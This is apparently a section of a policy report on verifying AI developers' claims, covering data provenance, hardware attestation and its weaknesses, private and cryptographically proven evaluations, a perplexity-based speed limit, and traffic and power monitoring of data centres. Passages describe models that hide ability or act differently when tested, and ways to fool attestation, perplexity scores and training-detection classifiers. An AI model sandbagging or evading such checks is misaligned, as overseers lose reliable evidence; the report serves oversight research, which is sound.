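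Even a filter that works as intended may not prevent harmful training. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model, one that behaves against its developer's intentions. Their stress test used a small research model and data written for the purpose, so it does not measure how often ordinary data has this effect. A verifier who cares about the model's behaviour therefore has to test the model as well as the data.

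Replay checks whether the developer used the declared data, so it doesn't help when that data is harmful. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave harmful data that the developer has committed to outside the scope of their audit.

### Where the data came from

A pirated copy of an e-book can be identical to a purchased one, and identical files have the same hash. A commitment therefore records what the developer used, but not how the developer got it.

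Signed source records can supply some of this information. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard for attaching such records to images and other files. A record can show who made the file, when and how, and which earlier files went into it. It contains a hash of the file and a digital signature, so a verifier can detect changes to either the file or the record. Creators can also use it to state whether they allow AI training. A developer could commit to these records along with the files, then prove that every file has a valid signature and permission for training.

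Cropping a photograph breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but the verifier then has to trust that software. Preparing data for training causes the same problem on a much larger scale, because developers routinely resize images and convert text to numbers. A fingerprint based on an image's appearance can help find the original record after an edit, but it is less exact than a hash.

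Many files have no signed record from their creator. For these, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes trusted computers that can certify which website a file came from. They cannot certify that the website's information is correct or that the website had the right to publish the file.

Signatures have a similar weakness, since anyone can photograph another person's picture and sign the new photo. The best evidence of permission would be a licence signed by the rights holder that includes the file's hash. Someone would still have to confirm that the signer owns the rights and decide whether the licence covers this use under the relevant law.

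### Outputs from other models

Training on another model's outputs can pass on some of that model's abilities, but the new model's training record does not include the computing that produced them. A verifier may therefore want to know that a developer did not train on such outputs. This is the hardest of the five claims to support because there is no complete list of AI-written text to compare the dataset with.

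Some image generators, including Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E, attach C2PA records that mark their outputs as synthetic. A valid record is good evidence that an image came from a model, but a missing one proves little, since people can strip the record from a file. Text copied from a chatbot usually carries no record. If the chatbot's owner kept hashes of its replies, the owner and the developer could look for exact matches in the training data, but they would miss reworded replies. The developer itself may not know whether its data includes AI-written text, because ordinary web pages contain such text without disclosing it.

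If the developer published the commitment to its dataset before another model existed, the dataset cannot contain that model's outputs.

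## Reports signed by the hardware

With attestation, the hardware that does a calculation also signs a report of the software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. This takes very little extra computing, while proofs and replays take a lot because someone has to go over the calculation again. However, the verifier has to trust the hardware.

Attestation relies on a TEE, the kind of sealed area that AFTUNE uses for its replays. On AI servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's main processor keeps encrypted. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature. Most of a model's calculations happen on a separate AI chip, which needs its own protection. Nvidia introduced that protection with the H100.

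### From the factory to the signed report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the process on an H100. The factory burns a secret key into each chip, where only one small security unit can read it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. A certificate that leads back to Nvidia confirms that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

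When a server starts up, the hardware hashes each program as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the processor adds each one to a protected register, which works roughly like this:

```
new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)
```

If the server loads programs A, B and C, the final value depends on all three and on their order. If an intruder alters B, the value will be different, and loading another program afterwards cannot restore it.

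The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the measurements. Without the random number, the operator could switch software and send an old report. The H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a setting or a piece of firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). The processor signs a separate report on the software the virtual machine started with.

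Next, the verifier checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It compares the chip's hashes with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware version, and a single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state. For the processor's report, the expected value comes from whoever built or reviewed the software.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a procedure in which the virtual machine receives the key for decrypting a model's weights only after the reports have matched. A customer's app can also hold back a prompt until the reports match. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

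### What the reports leave open

Two valid reports show that genuine hardware started software with a particular hash. To tie the reports to a particular model, the software can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in a spare field that the processor signs along with the measurements. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes this as the standard way to attach other data to a report. The field could also hold a hash of a prompt and its reply, which would link the reply to a set of weights, much as a FlashProve proof does.

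But this link is only as trustworthy as the software that fills in the field. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so a program that secretly copies every prompt to another server can still pass attestation. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that most software isn't built this way, and that AI companies may be reluctant to show their code.

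The measurement may also leave something out. Suppose a program records every request unless the operator turns recording off with a start-up option. If the hardware doesn't measure that option, the hash will be the same whether recording is on or off. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits found that such gaps were a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI system. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the operating system after start-up could also alter the program without changing the recorded measurement.

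Attesting one virtual machine gives no information about others on the same server. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the operator secretly diverts 1% of that capacity. The diverted capacity would perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.) To rule this out, the verifier would need to account for all the computing in the data centre.

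### How much it slows the chips

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured the slowdown on an H100 at ETH Zurich, a university. Most of the detailed figures for newer chips come from companies with an interest in the result. Nvidia tested its own B300, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the B200 for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor.

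| Who measured it | Chip | Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (university) | H100 | Inference | 4% to 8% |
| Nvidia (chip maker) | B300 | Inference | 1% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | B200 | Inference, tuned software | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | B200 | Training on eight chips | 10% to 13% |

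Protected chips lost a median of 3.5% of their normal speed across Nvidia's 14 test settings, which is a small loss. They reached the 98% of normal speed that Nvidia claims in its headline in only two of those settings.

The B200 figures vary so much because the delay comes from communication between the processor and the AI chip. Protection adds almost no time to the arithmetic, but it makes each command from the processor to the chip take about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with a popular serving program, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of the delay by bundling commands. In a simplified test, bundling reduced the extra time per step from 141% to 4%.

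During training, chips exchange much more data, and encrypting it accounts for the whole slowdown. With 8-bit arithmetic, which shortens the calculations but not the exchanges, encryption made training take 24% longer. All these tests used a single server. Large training runs use thousands of chips in many servers, and the confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a chip's memory and the network. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a large run.

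Even the higher figures are tiny compared with the cost of a cryptographic proof. A 3% slowdown raises the cost of $100 of inference to about $103, while proving all of it with FlashProve would add roughly $7,000.

### What the verifier has to trust

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the companies that made the chips, whereas a cryptographic proof is convincing whatever hardware produced it. Anyone who controls a chip maker's certificate keys could produce a valid report for any software without having a chip. That could be a rogue employee, a thief or a government that pressures the company. The verifier must also trust that the factory followed the design and that nobody altered the chip on its way to the data centre.

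Outsiders have little chance to check the firmware, because Nvidia keeps most of it secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer what many components do by intercepting messages and reading patents. When they tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers from outside the protected area, the chip hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. Public documents don't explain what all of these locations do. The researchers also found that a hostile operator could reorder, repeat or drop some commands to the chip, even though the contents were encrypted. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

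Chip makers also exclude some attacks from their guarantees. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the system should withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections to a chip or its memory, but it excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Intel or AMD provides the protection for the CPU's memory, and those companies exclude a different set of attacks.

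This difference mattered in October 2025, when researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign the processor's reports. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that an attacker could then run an AI program without any protection and still pass attestation. Nvidia's attestation failed too, because it relies on the processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged the research but repeated that Intel's protections aren't meant to cover such attacks, and AMD took the same position.

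Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the product's original purpose. A company that rents a cloud server wants to keep its data private from the cloud provider's staff and from other customers. The provider has locked rooms, cameras and a reputation to lose, so physical attacks are unlikely.

A developer that rents its chips is in a similar position when it becomes the prover. To forge a report with a physical attack, it would need access to somebody else's building or the provider's help. If the developer owns the data centre, the verifier is relying on hardware controlled by the one party with a reason to break it. The developer can open its servers whenever it likes, practise on spare machines, and spend months on the attack.

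### Ready for customers, but for rivals?

Supporters of attestation can point to existing private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil, in which the user's app checks an attestation report before sending any data. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could run the same check without seeing any user's data. The companies also have a commercial reason to fix attestation's weaknesses, since they are selling privacy to their customers.

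MIRI is more doubtful, and its *Summary* (2026) of the report by Scher and Thiergart warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow in MIRI's programme but not on its behalf, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. If outsiders cannot check how a company designs and makes its chips, attestation only shifts their trust from the operator to the chip maker. Gloria Z still thinks most of the security problems can be fixed.

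*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for an agreement between rival states, uses a stricter rule. Each country would treat every chip made outside its own borders as untrusted, even after inspecting it. The United States and China could therefore never both trust the same chip, so the design does not require a chip that both trust.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different provers. Harack seems right that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not against a great power. Attestation would probably also be good enough for a regulator auditing a developer that uses rented machines. A state, however, could pressure a chip maker within its borders and practise attacks in secret, and it might gain a great deal by cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is compatible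 with this view, rating attestation on AI chips as still needing research and development before it is fit for governance.

### Making the hardware checkable

One remedy is to publish the designs. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that develop open designs for security components, and says some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that AI chips include a fully open security mechanism, which would act as a trusted third party between states. Baker and colleagues say that well-vetted open designs still need to be developed and adopted in leading AI chips.

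An open design helps only if the factory followed it. Inspectors could take random chips from the data centre, scan their physical layout and compare it with the design, although Baker and colleagues regard this comparison as an unsolved problem too. Sampling could also miss a small number of rigged chips. If 100 chips out of 100,000 are rigged, inspecting 300 gives only a 26% chance of finding any. Those 100 chips would be enough for the secret training run in the earlier example.

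A scan also can't show whether the chip maker kept a copy of the secret key. Physically unclonable functions could reduce this risk by deriving a chip's identity from tiny random variations in its silicon, so that the factory never has to supply a key. Reports could also require signatures from several parties, so that no single company could forge one.

Chips could be altered after they pass inspection. Tamper-evident enclosures are sealed cases that show whether anyone has opened them. They would give a verifier some of the protection it has when a developer rents its servers, because even a developer that owned them couldn't touch the chips unnoticed. Baker and colleagues say that suitable enclosures still have to be designed and manufactured. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes never relying on seals alone and adding cameras, sensors and perhaps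 guards, because a capable state might find a way round the seals.

Few of these remedies would help with chips already in data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced unless verifiers can learn enough from devices attached outside them.

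## Private evaluation: what a verified test result shows

A TEE can provide a neutral place to run a test when the developer wants to hide its weights and the evaluator its questions. Both load their files into the same TEE, where the test runs, and each can use attestation to check which program handled the files. Sending the questions to the model over the internet protects only the weights, since the developer can record every question.

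### Trials on a small model and a large one

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code for testing the model on them. The TEE ran only code that both had approved. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the weights. Once the files were in place, the test took under two hours.

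The trial tested the secrecy procedure without any real secrets, because GPT-2 and the biology questions were both public. It therefore revealed nothing about the dangers of a current model. The participants learned that a government body and an AI company could agree on an evaluation and that each could approve or refuse every calculation in it.

An earlier OpenMined trial did answer a question about private data. Outside researchers wrote code using mock records from the French video site Dailymotion, which reviewed the code and let it run on its real records. They found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. In all of OpenMined's trials so far, the company holding the data could refuse any question. That is acceptable in a voluntary trial, but a regulator would need the power to insist, and Beers and Toner suggest legislation to grant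 it.

In 2026, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested private evaluation at the scale of a frontier model. It used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the largest version of GPT-2, and ran it on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a confidential-computing system from Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil's own account of the trial, names no developer that took part. The trial is good evidence that the method works at this size, but weaker evidence that a company would load secret weights into such a system.

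Pour Demain also wanted auditors to see more than the model's answers. Its design lets them copy activations, alter them, see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, and calculate how small changes to the input affect the output. McCann-Sayles and Verma argue that auditors can find many failures only with this kind of access.

They report that protection slowed these audits by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary inference. The tool that copies activations stops the serving software from bundling the processor's commands to the AI chip, so protection delays every command separately. Their breakdown lists GLM-5.1's percentages separately, so these times apparently come from another model:

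| How the model ran | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands bundled | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Commands sent one by one | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Commands sent one by one, with the auditor's tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The percentages don't include the slowdown from unbundling the commands. The protected run with the auditor's tool took almost five times as long as ordinary unprotected service. That is probably acceptable for an audit, which handles far fewer requests than a public service. The software could also keep the commands bundled for any layers the auditor isn't watching, though nobody had built this when the company published its account.

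Deeper access makes the developer's secrets harder to protect. A list showing whether a model answered each of 1,000 questions correctly contains at most 1,000 bits. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the outputs of all the layers for a single token take up about 4 MB at 16 bits per number. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out.

### Commit first, see the test afterwards

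A developer that doesn't want to load its weights into a shared machine could keep them and prove the test score instead. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, sets out a procedure for this:

1. The auditor chooses how to calculate the score and which range of scores to accept. Both sides know the model's architecture.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
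4. The developer runs the committed weights on the texts, then commits to the score and the intermediate numbers.
5. Working back from the score to the texts, the developer proves that each layer's calculation was correct, using sumchecks and lookup tables as in a proof of inference.
6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if it is valid and the score falls within the range.

The developer cannot adjust the model to suit the texts, because it must commit to the weights before seeing them. It could still prepare for texts of the same kind, or for the exact texts if they leaked. The auditor therefore needs texts that the developer has not seen and could not easily guess.

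The test also stays hidden only until step 3. Afterwards the developer can train its next model on the same texts, so the auditor needs new ones for every audit. If the test contained dangerous biological information, the auditor would be giving it to the developer. With a TEE, the developer never has to see the questions, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

Proving the score on a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of a model's main operations, run on artificial data, so they do not measure a complete audit. Checking a proof took less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models were about 17 to 20 MiB.

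Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, it would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. The developer has to commit to each model only once but must prove a score for every text. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 texts would take at least 36 hours on one chip.

FlashProve can already prove the same kind of forward pass for a much larger model, and the final scoring step took at most 1.5% of the proving time in zkLLMPoT's tests. A similar proof for a leading model is therefore probably feasible, but someone would still have to build it.

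The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", which is misleading. Training proofs like Kaizen's cover the steps that produced the weights, while zkLLMPoT covers only the finished model's score, so its proving time does not depend on how long training took. A developer could produce a proof just as valid for weights it had stolen or trained on forbidden data.

The auditor can choose other scores, such as the difference in a model's performance on texts about two groups of people, or how well it predicts a set of refusals. These scores all come from running the model on fixed texts. A test of hacking ability may require the model to write and run programs for hours, with each result affecting what it does next. The developer would have to prove that the model produced every token, and someone would have to vouch for the programs' outputs.

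### Low scores and hidden ability

A regulator with a verified score knows that the test ran on the committed weights, though it needs further evidence that customers are using the same weights. It also has to judge, without help from cryptography, whether the test brought out everything the model can do and whether the score is a good guide to danger.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If a model does well on unseen questions, it must have at least the ability those questions require. If it does badly, it may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Regulators most need evidence about dangerous abilities, but developers usually want to prove low scores on those tests, and low scores are weaker evidence.

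Suppose a committed model answers 40 out of 100 biology questions correctly when it has to reply at once, 62 when it can reason first, and 75 when it can also search the scientific literature. A developer could in principle prove any of these scores. If it proved only the 40, the proof would be valid, but the regulator would badly underestimate the model. Both sides therefore have to agree on the instructions, tools and time limits before the test, and the evaluator needs enough attempts to look for combinations that raise the score. The developer's safety filters can also hide an ability by blocking answers that the model itself would give.

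Further training can bring out even more. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports a comparison by Anthropic of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but after all training they scored 127 and 142.5 for overall ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for the later model o3, which was also about as good as GPT-4o at predicting text. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a test of a model before that stage could miss a large part of what its developer can later make it do.

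Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This is a forecast, though it comes from someone who can see unreleased models.

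Committing to the weights first does not prevent this, because the same weights can produce good answers in ordinary use and bad ones in anything that looks like a test. The developer may not know that the model behaves this way. Sending prompts that resemble customers' questions should help here, as it does with a provider that secretly swaps models. But a question about making a pathogen may look like a test however the auditor words it. Access to activations might help an auditor find out whether a model is giving worse answers than it can, which is one argument for the kind of audit that Pour Demain tried.

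### A speed limit based on perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI shows how much can depend on these judgements. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The measure Altman and Brockman suggested is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

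Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

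*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure on 22 November and published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on text from its own codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement and have to trust OpenAI that the models had not trained on that text.

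zkLLMPoT could in principle solve this problem, since its default score can be converted directly into perplexity. Each company would commit to its weights, and then an auditor would give all of them the same new text. The companies could compare their scores without showing one another their models, and none could misreport its result. This would also fill part of a gap in the proposal, which according to Constantin does not say who would check that companies obey the limits.

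The auditor would still have to make the scores comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. In the earlier example, a model that divided the same text into four tokens could give the whole text the same probability, 1/16, but its perplexity would be the fourth root of 16, or 2, so it would appear much better at prediction. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

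### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A perfect proof of every company's score would not remove any of these drawbacks.

Perplexity does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage begins. 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for overall ability against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. OpenAI's figures also support this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that they show little difference between GPT-4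 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might not have stopped GPT-5.2.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily worsen its score without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite.

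An auditor would notice an infinite score, but a company could inflate the score more subtly. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the company makes the model assign each of these tokens a probability a million times too low. This adds about 0.07 to the log-perplexity (the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 200). At the recent rate of progress in OpenAI's figures, that would hide more than five months of improvement.

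Privacy makes this trick harder to catch. An auditor who could see each token's probability would soon notice the pattern, but zkLLMPoT reveals only the total. The auditor could ask for separate scores on texts with and without the letter Z, but would first have to think of comparing them. The commit-then-challenge order doesn't help either. It prevents a company from improving its score on a particular test, but a company cheating under a perplexity limit wants a worse score, and it can make the model worse at predicting text before it sees the test.

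Larsen and colleagues argue that auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company hid. This is far more access than a proof of a score requires. A TEE might allow such work without revealing the weights, but the access Pour Demain designed does not include training the model. Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. For example, a company might have an honest reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could change the models' perplexity.

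Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies can no longer improve the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Exact scores would not reduce this risk.

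It is also unclear which score would be dangerous. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki, who expects transformative new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says companies may not be testing for them yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be. They would base it on whether people can still monitor what models do, so companies would need a separate way to measure that.

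### Is an imperfect limit still useful?

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these problems. They think it would slow AI development somewhat, that auditors would probably notice the worst cheating, and that companies could improve the rule over time. It is also more concrete than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. More efficient training can produce a better model without using more FLOP, so a limit on computing would miss the improvement, but the model's perplexity would normally fall.

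They do not expect such a limit to be enough on its own. They think it plausible that more reinforcement learning alone could make current models better at AI research than any human. Companies could also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended.

These seem good reasons to use perplexity as one measure among several. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much harder to prove cryptographically because they aren't simple calculations on a fixed text. The results depend on how hard the testers try and, for research speed, on what happens inside the company.

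Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. They could also change a test that seemed too easy to game, or ask why a model did badly on it. But Anthropic would have to trust them with much of the information that a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide.

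## Measuring chips and data centres from outside

A verifier that doesn't trust a data centre's chips can still measure how much power they draw and what data they exchange. It needs such measurements to check claims about everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose using network taps, which copy the data that passes between machines, and analogue sensors, which record physical quantities such as power. Technicians could fit some versions of both to chips already in use. Neither helps with data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

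### Limiting the traffic between machines

In large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 671 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, one set of gradients takes up about 1.3 TB. If a step takes ten seconds, each group has to send and receive more than 130 GB a second. During inference, the groups have no gradients to combine. A group of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second would send out only about 1.4 MB a second.

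Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, made these estimates and tested a simple cap on traffic between machines, set at a level that allows inference but cripples training. Their prototype had two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each.

| What the servers were doing | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB a second |
| Training that combines results only every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second |
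| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kB a second |

The suggested limit for this setup is 1 MB a second. All the inference stayed below it except when the servers first loaded a model. A verifier could make an exception for loading, in which data flows only one way.

The second row of the table shows DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for a while before the two combine their results. The bursts were easy to spot, but a cap would slow DiLoCo much less than ordinary training. The ordinary run sent more than 10 TB between the servers, which takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB a second and almost four months at a cap of 1 MB a second. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours under the same cap. On these figures, the cap slows ordinary training about 2,000-fold and DiLoCo about 20-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give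 a 100-fold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive one, so the verifier would need a tighter cap or an alarm for the bursts.

A cap reveals very little, because the verifier sees only how much data moves and the data can stay encrypted. For the same reason, the verifier cannot tell an approved model from a forbidden one. The prototype ran as software on the prover's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fool. A real limiter would have to be a separate device, like the one they cite, which the engineering firm Amodo Design built in 2026 from dedicated network processors.

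*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes adding a router that sends requests to groups of chips at random. This should make it harder to pass training updates, disguised as ordinary requests, between chosen groups. The company says its design would make it uneconomic to train a model at least ten times the size of today's largest.

### Measuring power

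Training on a text takes about three times as much computing as running the model over it, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether this difference shows up in nine readings that Nvidia chips can give every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and used them to build a classifier that labels work as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time across all the runs, including 421 disguised training runs.

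The researchers disguised training runs in five rounds, using methods such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and then taught the classifier to catch them. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen. In the last round, the people designing the disguises could study the previous version of the classifier, and the new version caught only 43% to 87% of runs with a disguise it had not seen. Training on several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of those runs, even with unfamiliar disguises, although the largest run used only eight chips.

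It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips serving customers would have about 3,000 false alarms at any moment. A verifier would do better to look for large groups of chips that stay flagged for days.

A verifier cannot tell training from inference by total energy use alone. Training on one million tokens takes about as much computation as inference on three million, so the verifier also needs to know how many tokens the chips processed.

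The nine readings come from the chips, so a developer who controls the software could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent this. A meter on the power cable would avoid the problem for power, but it cannot measure memory use. They used a smart plug as such a meter to check the readings of one desktop chip.

Measuring power once a second shows roughly when a developer's chips are busy, without revealing weights or data. More sensitive instruments can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which a magnetic sensor on a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the chip was running. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how precise the sensors may be and how often the sensors may take readings.

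### Compartmentalisation

Traffic and power patterns depend on current training methods. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks for a difference between frontier training and other workloads that would remain whatever training method was used.

Suppose that a group of chips answers two customers. Each answer depends on that customer's prompt, the weights and the serving code, and the other customer's conversation makes no difference to it. Anyone who had the prompt, weights and code could reproduce the answer from scratch with little computing. Work of this kind is compartmentalised. More exactly, the traffic must divide into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

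- Each input and each output is smaller than an agreed size.
- A machine can reproduce the output from its input and from weights and code that the developer committed to in advance.
- Reproducing it takes less than an agreed amount of computing.

The paper argues that inference naturally meets such conditions but that frontier training cannot. Suppose the limit on inputs is 2 MB, enough for a million tokens at two bytes each. The final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens depend on all of them, so reproducing those weights would take an input a million times the limit.

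A developer might try to pass off each training step as a separate piece of work. But each step starts from the weights and optimiser averages that the previous step produced, and the original commitment does not include these. For a trillion-parameter model, they could take up about 10 TB, five million times the limit.

Checking the property starts with taps that record hashes of the traffic. The developer lists which inputs and outputs belong together, and the verifier picks some pairs at random. The developer reruns them on a separate machine that starts with only the committed weights and code, and the verifier compares hashes of the results with those from the taps. The verifier doesn't need to read the prompts, weights or code. It also doesn't have to trust the machine, provided it can limit what goes into the machine and how much computing the machine does.

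According to the paper, a data centre could not pass its protocols during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to fool them. This is a stronger claim than anyone can make for a traffic cap, because it does not assume that developers keep using today's methods. The claim would fail if somebody found a way to divide training into millions of small, independent pieces. Modest improvements in compression would not close the gap, which is several millionfold. The claim covers only frontier training, so a small fine-tuning run might still fit within the limits.

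### Cankaya's system for existing data centres

A compartmentalised workload could still come from a forbidden model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a more ambitious design that would let a verifier check which model ran and what people used it for. Cankaya intends the design for rival states and existing data centres. In principle, engineers could build it from parts already on sale.

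The design depends heavily on physical surveillance of the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. The chips must be able to communicate with the outside only through tapped cables. Cankaya thinks blocking every hidden channel, such as radio signals or power-line fluctuations, is unrealistic, but keeping their bandwidth below kilobits a second is much more achievable. At one kilobit a second, sending out 1 TB of weights would take about 250 years.

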